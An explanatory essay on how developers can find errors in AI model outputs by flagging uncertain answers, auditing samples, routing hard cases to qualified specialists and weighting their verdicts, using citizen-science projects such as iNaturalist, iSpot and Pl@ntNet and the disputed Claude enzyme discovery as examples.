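Evenness was lower on average for pictures that volunteers got right than for those they got wrong or that nobody could identify, so it is a useful way to choose pictures for expert review. But a project can't work out from a difference in averages how many of the wrong answers a particular cut-off would catch. Evenness also can't separate pictures that an expert could identify from those that are too blurred, so experts will spend some time on pictures they can't identify.

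### Combining the two

*The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data* (Baker, Drury and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 259 citizen-science schemes and found out how 142 of them checked their records. Experts did at least some of the checking in 118 schemes, and community consensus played a part in 24. Fourteen schemes used automation, always combined with another method.

Baker and colleagues recommend a hierarchy in which automatic rules or community consensus would settle most records, and experts would review those that remained too uncertain. The rules would be based on how easily the species is confused with others, whether it is likely at that place and time, and how reliable the observer has been. Consensus suits records with a photograph of a species that many people recognise. Experts would probably still review records of species that are new to the scheme, rare, invasive or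 outside their usual range.

This proposal rests on reasoning, and Baker and colleagues didn't test how many errors it would let through. They also note that rules based on past records may reject a real sighting when a species moves into a new area. The equivalent for a model would be flagging every answer that reflects a recent discovery, such as the porcupine that was recognised as a separate species in 2025.

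The hierarchy saves the most work when easy cases greatly outnumber hard ones. Baker and colleagues say that a scheme devoted entirely to rare or invasive species may do best if experts check everything. A general chatbot resembles eBird because most questions it receives are about common subjects. A tool for insect taxonomists would have few easy cases to filter out.

### Signals that a model's answer may be wrong

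A developer can ask a model how confident it is in each answer. This is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it rates as 90% certain are right. But most tests reward guessing over admitting doubt. A model that is well calibrated on general knowledge can also be badly calibrated on a specialised subject such as beetles, so a beetle expert has to check its calibration there.

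Another option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The evenness index works here too, once a person or program has grouped answers that mean the same thing. Long responses first have to be split into separate claims. Generating ten answers takes more computing than generating one, but none of a specialist's time.

Changing the question slightly may reveal more than repeating it. Calderon and colleagues found that models that miss a stored fact in a quick answer can often recall it after reasoning. If the quick and reasoned answers differ, at least one is wrong, but matching answers may both rest on the same guess. For example, a model that has learned that most flies in a family have four bristles may answer "four" every time, even for the one species that has six.

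Comparing different models can help when one has learned something that another hasn't. But models learn from much of the same text, and a fact missing from the web is likely to be missing from all of them.

A subject's rarity is easy to estimate, for example from page views or the number of documents that mention it. The 2026 measurements suggest that rarity predicts some kinds of error much better than others. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested were much worse at recalling rare facts than popular ones. In *Beyond Questions*, however, GPT-5.4's statements about the least popular subjects were true somewhat more often than those about the most popular. Flagging rare subjects would therefore have done slightly worse than chance at finding the model's false statements. It would have been more useful for finding omissions, which were more common on these subjects. DeepSeek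 V3.2 showed a different pattern, so developers need to test rarity as a signal separately for each model.

User complaints cost almost nothing to collect, but they mostly reveal errors that users can notice. The people who rated inaccurate medical answers about as highly as doctors' answers in 2024 would have had no reason to complain. eBird lets users report misidentified photographs only if they submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year. A chatbot company could similarly give more weight to complaints from people whose earlier complaints were correct.

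An automated reviewer can also score each output. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) present a tool that uses such scores to help people decide which AI-written research papers to read. They tried it on 103 papers from FARS, a system that wrote more than 166 papers in about two and a half weeks. The automated reviewer gave 76% of the 103 papers a score between 5 and 6, so the score alone does little to help people choose among them.

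Pal and Mueller also looked at the automated reviewer's written criticisms. Criticisms of weak comparisons with existing methods and missing statistical checks were more common for papers with low scores. But the criticisms and the scores came from the same reviews, so this mainly shows that the reviewer was consistent. To find out whether either predicts real errors, specialists would have to read some papers with high scores and some with low ones.

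### When a case is worth a specialist's time

The stakes of an answer don't show whether it is wrong, but they affect how much doubt should trigger a review. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, a specialist would notice the error with probability $q$, an uncaught error does harm worth $L$, and a review costs $c$. The review prevents harm worth $pqL$ on average, so it is worth doing when

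$$p > \frac{c}{qL}$$

If a review costs 25 dollars, the specialist notices 90% of errors and an uncaught error costs 500 dollars, a review is worth its price when the chance of an error is above about 5.6%. For a drug dose where an error would cost 50,000 dollars, this threshold falls to about 0.06%, and a specialist should see almost every answer. For a hobbyist's question where an error costs 20 dollars, no review is worth its price. If there aren't enough specialists for every case above the threshold, the developer can rank the cases by the expected savings per dollar spent on review, $pqL/c$, and start with the highest.

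Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. An automatic check flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
| All outputs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Specialists review 610 cases and find an error in about one of every five, compared with one in 50 if they picked cases at random. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 100 hours instead of the nearly 1,700 needed to review all cases. Even if the specialists recognise every error they see, 80 errors remain in the unflagged outputs. A flagged output has a 20% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one less than 1%, so with a threshold of 5.6% the developer should review only the flagged outputs.

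The developer could also make the flag more sensitive. Suppose it then catches 80% of the wrong outputs but also flags 20% of the right ones. Specialists now have 2,120 cases to read, 1,510 more than before, and find 40 more errors. Only 2.6% of the additional cases are wrong, which is below the threshold, even though 7.5% of all flagged cases are wrong. The extra reviews would be worth their cost only if each missed error did more than about $1,050 of harm.

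### Errors that everyone agrees on

Of the 200 errors, the 80 that pass are probably the ones that look normal, that the model repeats each time and that no user questions. On iNaturalist, agreement can make such errors even harder to find, because it removes a record from those that still need identifying.

In *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs*, Rosa, Cavallari and Salvador (2022) reviewed all 4,983 iNaturalist records of land snails and slugs from Brazil. The site's computer vision typically suggested European or North American species, and other users sometimes confirmed the wrong name. A snail specialist checking only records marked "Needs ID" would then miss the mistake. Rosa and colleagues add that once many users have confirmed a mistake, correcting it is nearly impossible, because an expert's vote counts the same as anyone else's. They don't report how often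 users confirmed wrong names.

A second opinion is much less useful if it depends on the first. Suppose the first name on a record is wrong 10% of the time. If second reviewers judge independently, accepting every right name and one in ten wrong ones, about 1% of the confirmed records will be wrong. If half of the second reviewers instead accept whatever name they see, the figure rises to almost 6%, even though the vote count on a confirmed record looks the same.

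Ten samples from one model may agree because they share a mistaken assumption, and a general rater may then approve the answer because it sounds right, so it is not flagged for a specialist. If the developer trains the model on the errors that specialists find in flagged answers, those errors should become less common, while the unflagged ones remain. A flag that once caught 60% of errors may then catch a much smaller share, but the specialists will see only that flagged answers contain fewer errors than before.

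### What audit samples cost

The remedy is an audit sample, a set of cases drawn at random for specialists to review, flagged or not. A wrong answer that everyone agrees on is as likely to be in the sample as any other output. iNaturalist's accuracy experiments use this method, asking experts to identify a random selection of records.

Audits are expensive when errors are rare, because they need large samples. In the example, a random audit of 400 unflagged outputs would find about three errors. From that, the developer could conclude only that between 15 and 200 errors had probably gone unflagged. The flag might therefore catch anywhere from 37% to 89% of all errors. Even if the audit found no errors, as many as 70 could remain.

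An audit has to find roughly 43 missed errors to estimate their rate to within about 30% of its true value. With one error in every 117 unflagged outputs, that takes about 5,000 reviews, spread over several batches of this size. Those reviews outnumber the flagged cases in one batch by more than eight to one. If the model improves and the rate of missed errors halves, the audit has to be twice as large.

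Developers can find more errors in an audit by sampling error-prone groups more heavily. Suppose a tenth of the unflagged outputs concern rare subjects and contain 60 of the 80 missed errors. An audit of 200 outputs from this group and 200 from the rest would find about 13 errors instead of three. The developer would have to weight the two groups by their true sizes to estimate the total number of missed errors, and that estimate would be only moderately more precise. The 200 outputs on rare subjects may also need almost as many different specialists.

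It is cheaper to test the flag with planted errors, as Streby and colleagues did with eBird. If specialists write 100 plausible wrong answers and the flag catches 60, its catch rate for errors of that kind is between about 50% and 70%. That estimate is far more precise than the 400-case audit's and takes a quarter as many cases. But specialists can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and a random audit can also find errors nobody expected.

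Rosa and colleagues went through every Brazilian snail record and found photographs of two species that scientists had thought might be extinct, and of two that may be new to science. They could read every record because there were fewer than 5,000. They also had the specialist literature and three museum collections to check the records against.

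## Matching each hard case to a qualified person

A snail specialist can do little to check a flagged answer about case law, so a person or program has to decide who sees each case. iNaturalist usually lets specialists choose their own cases, but in 2024 it also tried choosing people itself.

### Specialists who pick their own cases

Identifiers on iNaturalist choose which records to work on. They can filter the site's Identify page by group and place, for example to lady beetles in California that still need a name. In *Identifying the Identifiers*, Campbell and colleagues (2023) found that the most specialised quarter of identifiers made 84% of the identifications.

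This requires very little from the project, and it uses knowledge that no database holds, because specialists know which beetles they can't tell apart in a photograph and skip those. But a record that nobody finds interesting may wait for years. The filters also rely on the name a record already has. Someone who searches for *Hippodamia sinuata* won't see a photograph of one that another user has labelled *H. convergens*, though someone who browses the whole genus will.

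A developer could do the same with test questions by letting specialists browse a model's answers in their own field and mark the ones they feel able to judge. Real conversations are harder to share because users expect privacy. Browsing is also slower than with photographs. An expert can take in a picture of a beetle in a second, but deciding whether a thousand-word answer is worth checking may take almost as long as checking it.

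### Inviting people by their past work

For its first accuracy experiment, in January 2024, iNaturalist needed verdicts on 1,000 randomly drawn records, including ones that no specialist would have picked. It treated people as qualified to judge a species or group if they had made at least three "improving" identifications of it, meaning that they were the first to suggest a name the community later agreed with. Suppose one person calls a photograph a butterfly, a second calls it a red admiral and a third agrees. The first two get credit for butterflies, but only the second gets credit for red admirals. The third gets none, so nobody can qualify just by agreeing with others.

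iNaturalist started with everyone who qualified, then dropped people at random as long as each record kept five candidates, or as many as it had. According to iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*, this left 1,232 people to invite, and 887 of them (72%) took part within the two weeks allowed. They covered 96% of the records, with about four verdicts on each. Many people received only one record, and nobody received more than 100.

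Inviting five people per record protects well against non-replies. If each person has a 28% chance of not replying, independently of the others, all five will fail to reply for about two records in 1,000. However, about 40 records got no verdict. Most of these probably had fewer than five candidates, and iNaturalist confirms that some had none. A record with only one candidate has a 28% chance of getting no reply, so non-replies affect the rarest subjects most.

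Several participants complained that iNaturalist had sent them records from places they didn't know. One who knew only North American species got records from Russia, and another, based in Canada, got one from India. Scott Loarie, who organised the experiment, agreed that place matters. He could identify the smooth-handed ghost crab in eastern Australia, where he had two alternatives to consider, but not in Southeast Asia, where there are about six. To name a species, an identifier has to know the local alternatives. Loarie expected people who didn't know them to give a vaguer answer, such as the genus, rather than a wrong one, which protects the accuracy estimate but leaves the species unchecked.

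The third experiment, in March 2024, used 10,000 records and drew more than 2,750 participants. iNaturalist (2024) acknowledged that it still needed to match people to places better. Some unqualified people also met the three-identification rule. One participant received a record of a *Diplotaxis* beetle after identifying only three beetles of that genus, all in their own photographs and all by accepting computer suggestions they couldn't verify.

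Another participant raised a more serious problem with how iNaturalist chose people, which was by the name a record already had. Suppose some overconfident identifiers keep naming a species from photographs that show only enough to identify the genus, and agree with each other. They will earn the credit for that species, and iNaturalist will then ask them to check those same records. More careful people, who stopped at the genus, won't qualify.

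The same thing could happen if a developer used a model's answer to decide who should check it. If the model mistook one virus for another, its answer would go to a specialist in the wrong virus. It would be safer to choose the specialist based on the question and any evidence the user supplied, and to prefer someone who also knows the likely alternatives.

Still, invitations can bring neglected records to the right person. One participant in the third experiment received a photograph of a salamander from Mexico and identified it as *Bolitoglossa dofleini*. A quick search of the literature and museum databases found no record of that species there. The participant was waiting for other specialists to confirm the identification.

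### Whether a good record predicts a good verdict

An earlier iNaturalist experiment used more than 3,000 expert identifications to test whether past work predicts accuracy. For each record, Loarie added up its identifiers' "wins" in that group (improving identifications) and their "fails" (names the community had rejected). A statistical model estimated that a record had a 99% chance of being right if its identifiers had 200 wins and no fails between them, and a 62% chance if they had ten wins and ten fails.

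With no wins or fails, the estimated error rate was 4%. A long record of success cut it to 1%, while a mixed record raised it to 38%. If this holds for model outputs, a developer may learn more from a few rejected verdicts than from many accepted ones.

However, these scores measure agreement with the community, which isn't always right. As one user pointed out, an expert who corrects a popular mistake may collect fails, while the person who first suggested the wrong name collects wins. Routing by these scores could send the hardest cases to people who share the common misconception.

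### Credentials and training

Some participants in the 2024 experiments distrusted the semi-anonymous people whom iNaturalist had chosen. iNaturalist attributed some of this distrust to discomfort with reputations earned on its site. The alternative is to choose people whose expertise is already documented outside the project.

*Determining Minnesota bee species' distributions and phenologies* (Satyshur, Evans and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Minnesota Bee Atlas relied on iNaturalist's users for many bees but asked named taxonomists to check a subset of Research Grade records from *Andrena*, *Lasioglossum* and *Nomada*, three genera whose species are hard to tell apart. Other specialists confirmed difficult specimens from the project's nest-traps. One identified all the wasps of a single family, and two more verified one other wasp species.

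A developer who recruits "biologists", or even "entomologists", couldn't make assignments this narrow. Publications are a better guide because taxonomists' papers name the groups they have worked on. Journal editors find reviewers in much the same way. But searching publications misses amateurs who have never published, including some of iNaturalist's best identifiers.

The Bee Atlas also trained people for the easier work. Satyshur and colleagues taught 44 volunteers to survey bumble bees, expecting about 90% of the bees to belong to four easily recognised species. The volunteers counted and released those. They photographed any bee that they couldn't readily identify or that belonged to a species of conservation concern, and Elaine Evans checked all the photographs. Volunteers identified 89% of the bees, Evans verified 10%, and the remaining 1% were in photographs too poor to use.

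This worked because the researchers knew in advance which species were easy. Gravity Spy, a Zooniverse project that classifies bursts of noise in gravitational-wave detectors, instead adjusts the work to each volunteer. Newcomers start with a few easy types of noise. Once they have classified enough examples that experts had already labelled, the project gives them more types and harder images. This training needs many examples with known answers, so it would work better for common errors in medical advice than for questions about one rare genus of flies.

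### Learning to defer

All these methods sort people into qualified and unqualified. Machine-learning researchers have developed a more precise approach called learning to defer. A program called a router estimates how likely the model and each expert are to be wrong about a particular case, then sends the case to the model or expert with the lowest expected loss.

Let $e_0(x)$ be the model's chance of being wrong on case $x$, and $e_j(x)$ the chance that expert $j$ is wrong. Let $c_j$ be the cost of asking that expert, as a fraction of the harm one error would do. Asking expert $j$ is worthwhile if

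$$e_0(x) > e_j(x) + c_j$$

If several experts meet this condition, the router picks the one with the lowest $e_j(x) + c_j$. Suppose a model has answered a question about a fly, and an error would cost 500 dollars. A general entomologist charges 20 dollars and a fly specialist charges 50.

| Who decides | Chance of error | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| General entomologist | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
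| Fly specialist | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The case should go to the fly specialist. If the question were about houseflies and the model had only a 3% chance of error, the router should accept the model's answer, because that risk would be too small to justify the cost of asking either person.

To train a router, researchers need a set of cases with the right answer $y$, the model's answer $h(x)$ and each expert's answer $m_j(x)$. If $r(x)$ is the router's choice, with 0 standing for the model, the loss on one case is

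$$\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] + \sum_j \mathbf{1}[r(x)=j]\left(\mathbf{1}[m_j(x)\neq y] + c_j\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The router pays 1 if whoever it chose was wrong, plus the fee if it asked a person. Training tries to make the average loss as small as possible.

This loss is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever the router changes its choice, and standard training methods need a loss that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and try to prove that minimising it also produces a good router. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) presents new surrogate losses with such proofs. In experiments, they beat earlier methods when a perfect router was possible, and matched the best known results on synthetic data when it wasn't.

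The paper leaves broader tests on real data for future work, especially where experts' fields overlap. It also suggests extending the method to rare categories and to experts who are new to the router. A developer routing specialised questions would face all these difficulties at once.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* also proposes using the method with language models, by passing uncertain questions to more specialised models. Routing to models is easier than routing to people, because a developer can measure how often a specialised model is wrong by giving it thousands of test questions, far more than a beetle taxonomist would agree to answer.

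More recent papers address some practical limits on consulting experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) deals with a limited budget for consultations, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a changing pool of experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) combines language models with experts who have more cases than they can handle at once.

Delays are likely to be a serious problem in narrow fields. The simple rule sends every hard question about flies to the same fly specialist, who soon has a long queue. If the wait adds 40 dollars to the cost of asking, the specialist's total in the example rises from 0.15 to 0.23, and the general entomologist becomes the better choice.

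### Too few cases to learn from

A router needs a lot of evidence about each expert. A developer needs about 140 marked answers from each person to distinguish reliably between someone who is wrong 5% of the time and someone who is wrong 15% of the time. If questions about a genus of flies come up ten times a year, collecting that many answers would take 14 years.

The developer also needs to know the right answer to each question. A textbook or a large panel can supply it on a common subject, but on a rare one the only people who know it may be the experts whose accuracy the developer is trying to measure.

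One way around this is to borrow evidence from related subjects. iNaturalist already gives someone who correctly names a red admiral credit for butterflies in general. But skill doesn't always carry over, as Loarie's ghost crab shows. There is also no agreed classification of all the subjects people ask chatbots about. Tailor and colleagues (2024) studied routers that can handle an expert who was not in their training data, using a small sample of that expert's answers. This reduces the evidence needed from each new expert, but someone still has to mark the sample.

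For rare subjects, it is probably better to ask specialists whether they can judge a question than to let a router decide. A developer could draw up a shortlist from publications and past work, show each person the question, and let them decline or name someone better. Specialists can misjudge what they know, but their self-assessment is usually more reliable than a router's prediction based on three past verdicts. The developer should pay people for declining, or at least not penalise them, because otherwise they have a reason to guess.

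### A discovery that few people could judge

Sometimes only a few people in the world can judge a claim, and they may all have a stake in it. This happened in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported a finding in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria.

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20 candidate systems, each with a written report for people to read. One candidate had a long row of repeated DNA beside the enzyme's gene. This layout resembled part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for gene editing.

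In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that surveys of this kind normally end with experts reviewing the results by hand, which becomes a bottleneck as the databases grow. The agents took over much of that work. But Anthropic also said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the pattern, which was a claim about what other people knew.

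Anthropic had the expertise. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, Recul reported. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, also reviewed the report and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Any of the routing methods above might have picked Zhang, but even an outstanding reviewer can't be expected to know about another laboratory's unpublished work.

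Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then told The New York Times that his team had already found the same thing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). He said the team had studied these enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had published nothing. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that many people in the field knew about such systems.

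The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Mestre's team had also shared its unpublished research with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. Mestre later told CNN that he wasn't accusing the company of deliberately taking his work, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

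Anthropic's claim that nobody had published the finding and Mestre's claim that his team already had it could both be true. A search for researchers who had published on related enzymes might have led Anthropic to Copenhagen. But Anthropic could have learned about the unpublished work only by asking the team, which would have had good reasons not to answer.

### Rivals and secrets

If Anthropic had asked Mestre to review the finding before the announcement, he would have been in an awkward position, however honest he was. He would have learned that a large company was about to publish something his team had worked on for years. To explain why it wasn't new, he would have had to reveal his own results to that company. He could also have delayed his review while his team finished a paper.

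Academic journals ask reviewers to declare conflicts of interest, and many let authors name people who shouldn't review their paper. This works when an editor has 50 possible reviewers. If there are only five, and three work together while the other two compete with them, excluding everyone with a conflict leaves nobody to review the paper.

It may be better to ask a specialist with a conflict of interest for evidence than for a verdict. Mestre has a stake in whether the finding counts as new, but a dated file describing the same repeats would be useful regardless. Each side could give its file to a neutral person, such as a journal editor, who would reveal only whether the two descriptions match. The editor would need much less expertise to compare them than to judge the biology. So far, as Recul points out, outsiders can't compare the two bodies of work.

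Confidentiality is a problem for ordinary users too. A scientist who asks a chatbot about an unpublished idea may get an answer that only a few people can check, and the most qualified of them may be the scientist's closest rival. The developer could ask the scientist for permission before showing anyone the conversation. It could also write a new question that tests the same point without the user's details, though in a field of five people the question alone might reveal the idea.

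A developer that makes mistakes here can lose its specialists. Mestre said he would stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A company can replace a general rater, but it may not be able to replace one of the few people who understand a family of viral enzymes.

### When nobody is qualified

Some questions have no qualified reviewer. In its accuracy experiments, iNaturalist marked records as "uncertain" if it could not find a suitable person or got no reply. A developer could likewise mark unchecked answers as uncertain and keep them out of its training data, rather than treat the nearest available biologist's verdict as expert. A biologist in a neighbouring field may still help by ruling out some errors, as long as the record shows what they checked.

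Developers can sometimes write test questions that need no expert judge by starting from a fact they already know. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions built this way. In one, the model must use data on the RNA in a sample to identify the virus that has infected a patient. A separate laboratory test had already identified the virus, so developers can check the model's answer against that result.

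Up to five experts tried each of the 99 questions, but no expert could answer 23 of them. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model tested at the time, solved 30% of those 23 on average. If Anthropic had relied on the experts' verdicts, it couldn't have told these right answers from wrong ones. One limit of the method is that a question neither people nor models can solve may be either extremely hard or impossible, even though its author had to show that the relevant signal was in the data.

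It also works only for facts that someone can establish separately, which may take an experiment if the discovery is new. Scientists in Anthropic's laboratory found that the repeats beside the viral enzyme turn into separate short RNA molecules when the virus infects a bacterium. Other laboratories can repeat that test without having studied the system for four years. But no reviewer can settle what the system does for the virus, because that is still unknown.

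## Combining verdicts and testing the experts

When a developer sends a hard case to several qualified people, their answers will sometimes differ, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. This decision matters most when one specialist disagrees with several people who know less.

All votes count equally on iNaturalist, so three casual users who call a beetle *Hippodamia convergens* outvote one specialist who calls it *H. sinuata*, 75% to 25%. Equal voting is easy to understand and requires no information about who knows what. Other sites have tried to improve on it by giving some people's votes more weight.

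### Reputation in eight groups

*Crowdsourcing the identification of organisms* (Silvertown, Harvey and colleagues, 2015) describes iSpot, a site that began in Britain in 2009. Each user has a separate reputation in each of eight groups: birds, fish, amphibians and reptiles, mammals, invertebrates, plants, fungi and lichens, and everything else.

When one iSpot user suggests that a butterfly is a Ringlet and another agrees, the site adds their reputations for invertebrates. If the total passes a threshold, the site marks Ringlet as the "likely ID". If two names pass, it chooses the one with the higher total. The agreement also raises the first user's reputation by up to one point, depending on the second user's own reputation. The second user gains no reputation for agreeing.

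iSpot started by giving high reputations to a small number of known experts. Other users then earned theirs by suggesting names that well-regarded people agreed with. The designated experts contributed to 60% of identifications in January 2010 but only 40% four years later, while the share of records that got a name stayed above 90%. So the other users could handle the growing volume, but we can't tell from these figures whether they were as accurate as the experts.

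As an outside check, Silvertown and colleagues submitted 46,736 British plant and moth records to iRecord, a site where experts verify sightings. The experts examined only 3,287 of them, and confirmed 94% of the plants and 92% of the moths. These are good results, but the experts may not have chosen the records at random. With so many to check, they could easily have started with the simple ones.

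Eight groups are also very few, so a beetle expert and a starfish expert earn the same reputation for invertebrates. Someone who has learned British plants, of which there are fewer than 2,000 species, gets the same credit as someone who knows South Africa's 22,000. Silvertown and colleagues think the system works anyway, partly because experts mostly stick to what they know and give vaguer names when unsure. Reviewers of AI outputs might not behave this way if a developer paid them per verdict.

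An iSpot reputation can also never fall, so it leaves out useful information. On iNaturalist, a record of rejected names was a strong sign that an identifier's next name might be wrong.

### What one vote is worth

For a simple question, probability theory gives the best weight for each vote. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone votes. Judge $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whichever answer is true, and the judges make their mistakes independently. The odds in favour of A are then

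$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \prod_{i \text{ says } A} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \; \prod_{i \text{ says } B} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each judge adds a weight of

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

to the answer they choose, and the answer with the larger total is more likely to be right. Someone who only guesses has $p = 0.5$ and a weight of zero. Someone who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

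Suppose three generalists, each right 60% of the time, say A, and one specialist, right 90% of the time, says B.

| | Chance of being right | Odds, $p/(1-p)$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Three generalists who agree | | 3.4 | 1.22 |
| The specialist | 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |

The odds in favour of the specialist are 9 divided by 3.375, or about 2.7 to 1, so the specialist is right with probability 0.73. It would take six generalists to outweigh the specialist.

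The three generalists can never change the decision on this panel, because their combined weight is less than the specialist's. Their votes still help judge how certain the answer is. If all three agree with the specialist, the answer is right with probability 0.97. A developer could therefore accept the answer when everyone agrees and pay a second specialist only when the generalists object.

This calculation depends on there being only two plausible answers. Suppose instead that there are 100 possible species and that people who make a mistake pick one of the other 99 at random. Three generalists would then almost never agree on a wrong name, so their agreement would easily outweigh the specialist's verdict. In practice, mistakes are rarely random. People who misidentify a rare beetle tend to choose the same common lookalike, so the choice is again close to one between two answers.

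A developer also has to estimate $p$ for each person, often from very few cases. If the developer used the raw success rate, a specialist who had been right in two cases out of two would have $p = 1$ and an infinite weight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to everybody's record. Two right answers out of two then give $p = 3/4$ and a weight of 1.10, while 20 out of 20 give $p = 21/22$ and a weight of 3.04.

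### Learning the weights from the votes

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can try to estimate them and the judges' accuracy together. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It first takes the most popular answer to each question as correct, then compares each judge's answers with these to estimate how often that judge gives each possible answer when another is true. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

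This works well when there are few possible answers and each judge casts many votes. It's impractical for identifying species, as Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*. Their data from Pl@ntNet, a plant identification app, came from south-western Europe and covered 11,425 species and 823,251 users, so the method would have to estimate about $10^{14}$ numbers from nine million votes.

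A simpler approach is to weight people by how often they agree with the majority. But many species are so rare that few users know them, and an expert who names one correctly may be in the minority. Lefort and colleagues point out that botanical experts could then get less weight than the average user.

Pl@ntNet instead counts how many different species each user has identified correctly. A plant that the user found and photographed counts ten times as much as one in somebody else's picture, because a person in the field can see more of the plant and its surroundings. If the total is $n$, the user's weight is

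$$w = n^{0.5} - n^{0.2} + 0.74$$

Pl@ntNet gives a new user a weight of 0.74, someone who has correctly identified eight species 2.05, and someone who has identified 100 a weight of 8.23. It accepts a name if the name's supporters have a combined weight of at least 2 and at least 70% of all the weight on that record. It then recounts the species each user has identified correctly, recalculates the weights and repeats the process.

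A user with eight species can therefore get a record accepted without anyone else's vote. Pl@ntNet has only about 1.3 votes per record, so requiring two votes would reject at least two thirds of its records. Lefort and colleagues tested the rule on 26,811 records that at least one of 98 known botanists had identified, treating the botanists' identifications as correct. They found that weighting users by the variety of species they knew improved the results.

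The formula suits broad experts better than narrow ones, though. Someone who has studied a single genus of eight species for 20 years has a weight of 2.05, while three newcomers who agree have a combined weight of 2.23. The species name the newcomers chose would rank first, but Pl@ntNet would not accept it because it would have only 52% of the total weight. A person who knew 100 common garden plants and nothing about that genus would easily outweigh the specialist. To check AI outputs on rare subjects, a developer would need a separate weight for each field, and would have far less evidence for each one.

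iNaturalist has considered weights too. On the forum thread *research grade* (Russo, 2018), Scott Loarie described a method that Grant Van Horn and colleagues had just published, which estimates the skill of each identifier and the risk that each record is wrong at the same time. Loarie said that systems of this kind could separate risky records from safe ones better than the Research Grade rule does. But in iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment Update*, the organisation worried that such a system might turn identification into a game, or put people off because they couldn't see why one record was Research Grade and another wasn't. In the years since, iNaturalist has kept equal votes.

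### When several votes are really one

All these calculations assume that people make mistakes independently. Identifiers on iNaturalist see the computer's suggestion and the names others have already given, so their mistakes are often correlated.

In the earlier example, suppose the three generalists all clicked on the same computer suggestion, which is right 60% of the time, without checking it. Their three votes contain no more information than one. The odds in favour of the specialist are 9 divided by 1.5, or 6 to 1, so the specialist is right with probability 0.86 instead of 0.73. If ten people clicked on the suggestion, the probability would still be 0.86, but the formula would count their votes as independent and put the odds against the specialist.

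Methods that learn weights from the votes can make this worse. If the generalists usually copy the same suggestion, that suggestion usually becomes the majority answer. The method then rates the generalists as very accurate, because they nearly always match the majority, and rates the specialist who keeps correcting them as unreliable. More data of the same kind would reinforce those ratings.

People copy identifications from experts as well as from computers. In *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a forum thread, a user described a culture in southern Africa of agreeing with well-known experts because of their reputation rather than the evidence. If four people agree with an expert in this way, the record is still only as reliable as that expert. The expert's identification is more likely to be right than a computer's guess, but nobody else has checked it.

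A developer can prevent some of this by hiding earlier verdicts until each reviewer has answered. The model's answer is harder to hide, because the reviewer has to judge it. The developer could ask the specialist the user's question first and show the model's answer afterwards. This takes more time, but a specialist who has already written that a fly has six bristles won't easily accept an answer that gives four.

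A project that keeps old data can sometimes recover independence afterwards. When iNaturalist tested its consensus against experts in 2018, it used the names experts had added during the past year as the answer key and compared them with the votes as they stood a year earlier, according to Loarie. The experts couldn't have influenced those earlier votes.

### How accurate iNaturalist's consensus is

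Despite these problems, simple voting seems to work well for most iNaturalist records. The best evidence comes from the accuracy experiments described earlier, in which iNaturalist invited people it calls validators to check random records. A record counts as correct if the validators give the same name or a more precise one, wrong if they reject the name, and uncertain if they can't confirm it, disagree with each other or don't reply.

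iNaturalist reported that the largest early round, in March 2024, sampled 10,000 records from the whole site, and that 95% of the Research Grade records among them were correct. In the two smaller rounds before it, the figures were 95% and 97%. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reported 95% again after a fourth round in May.

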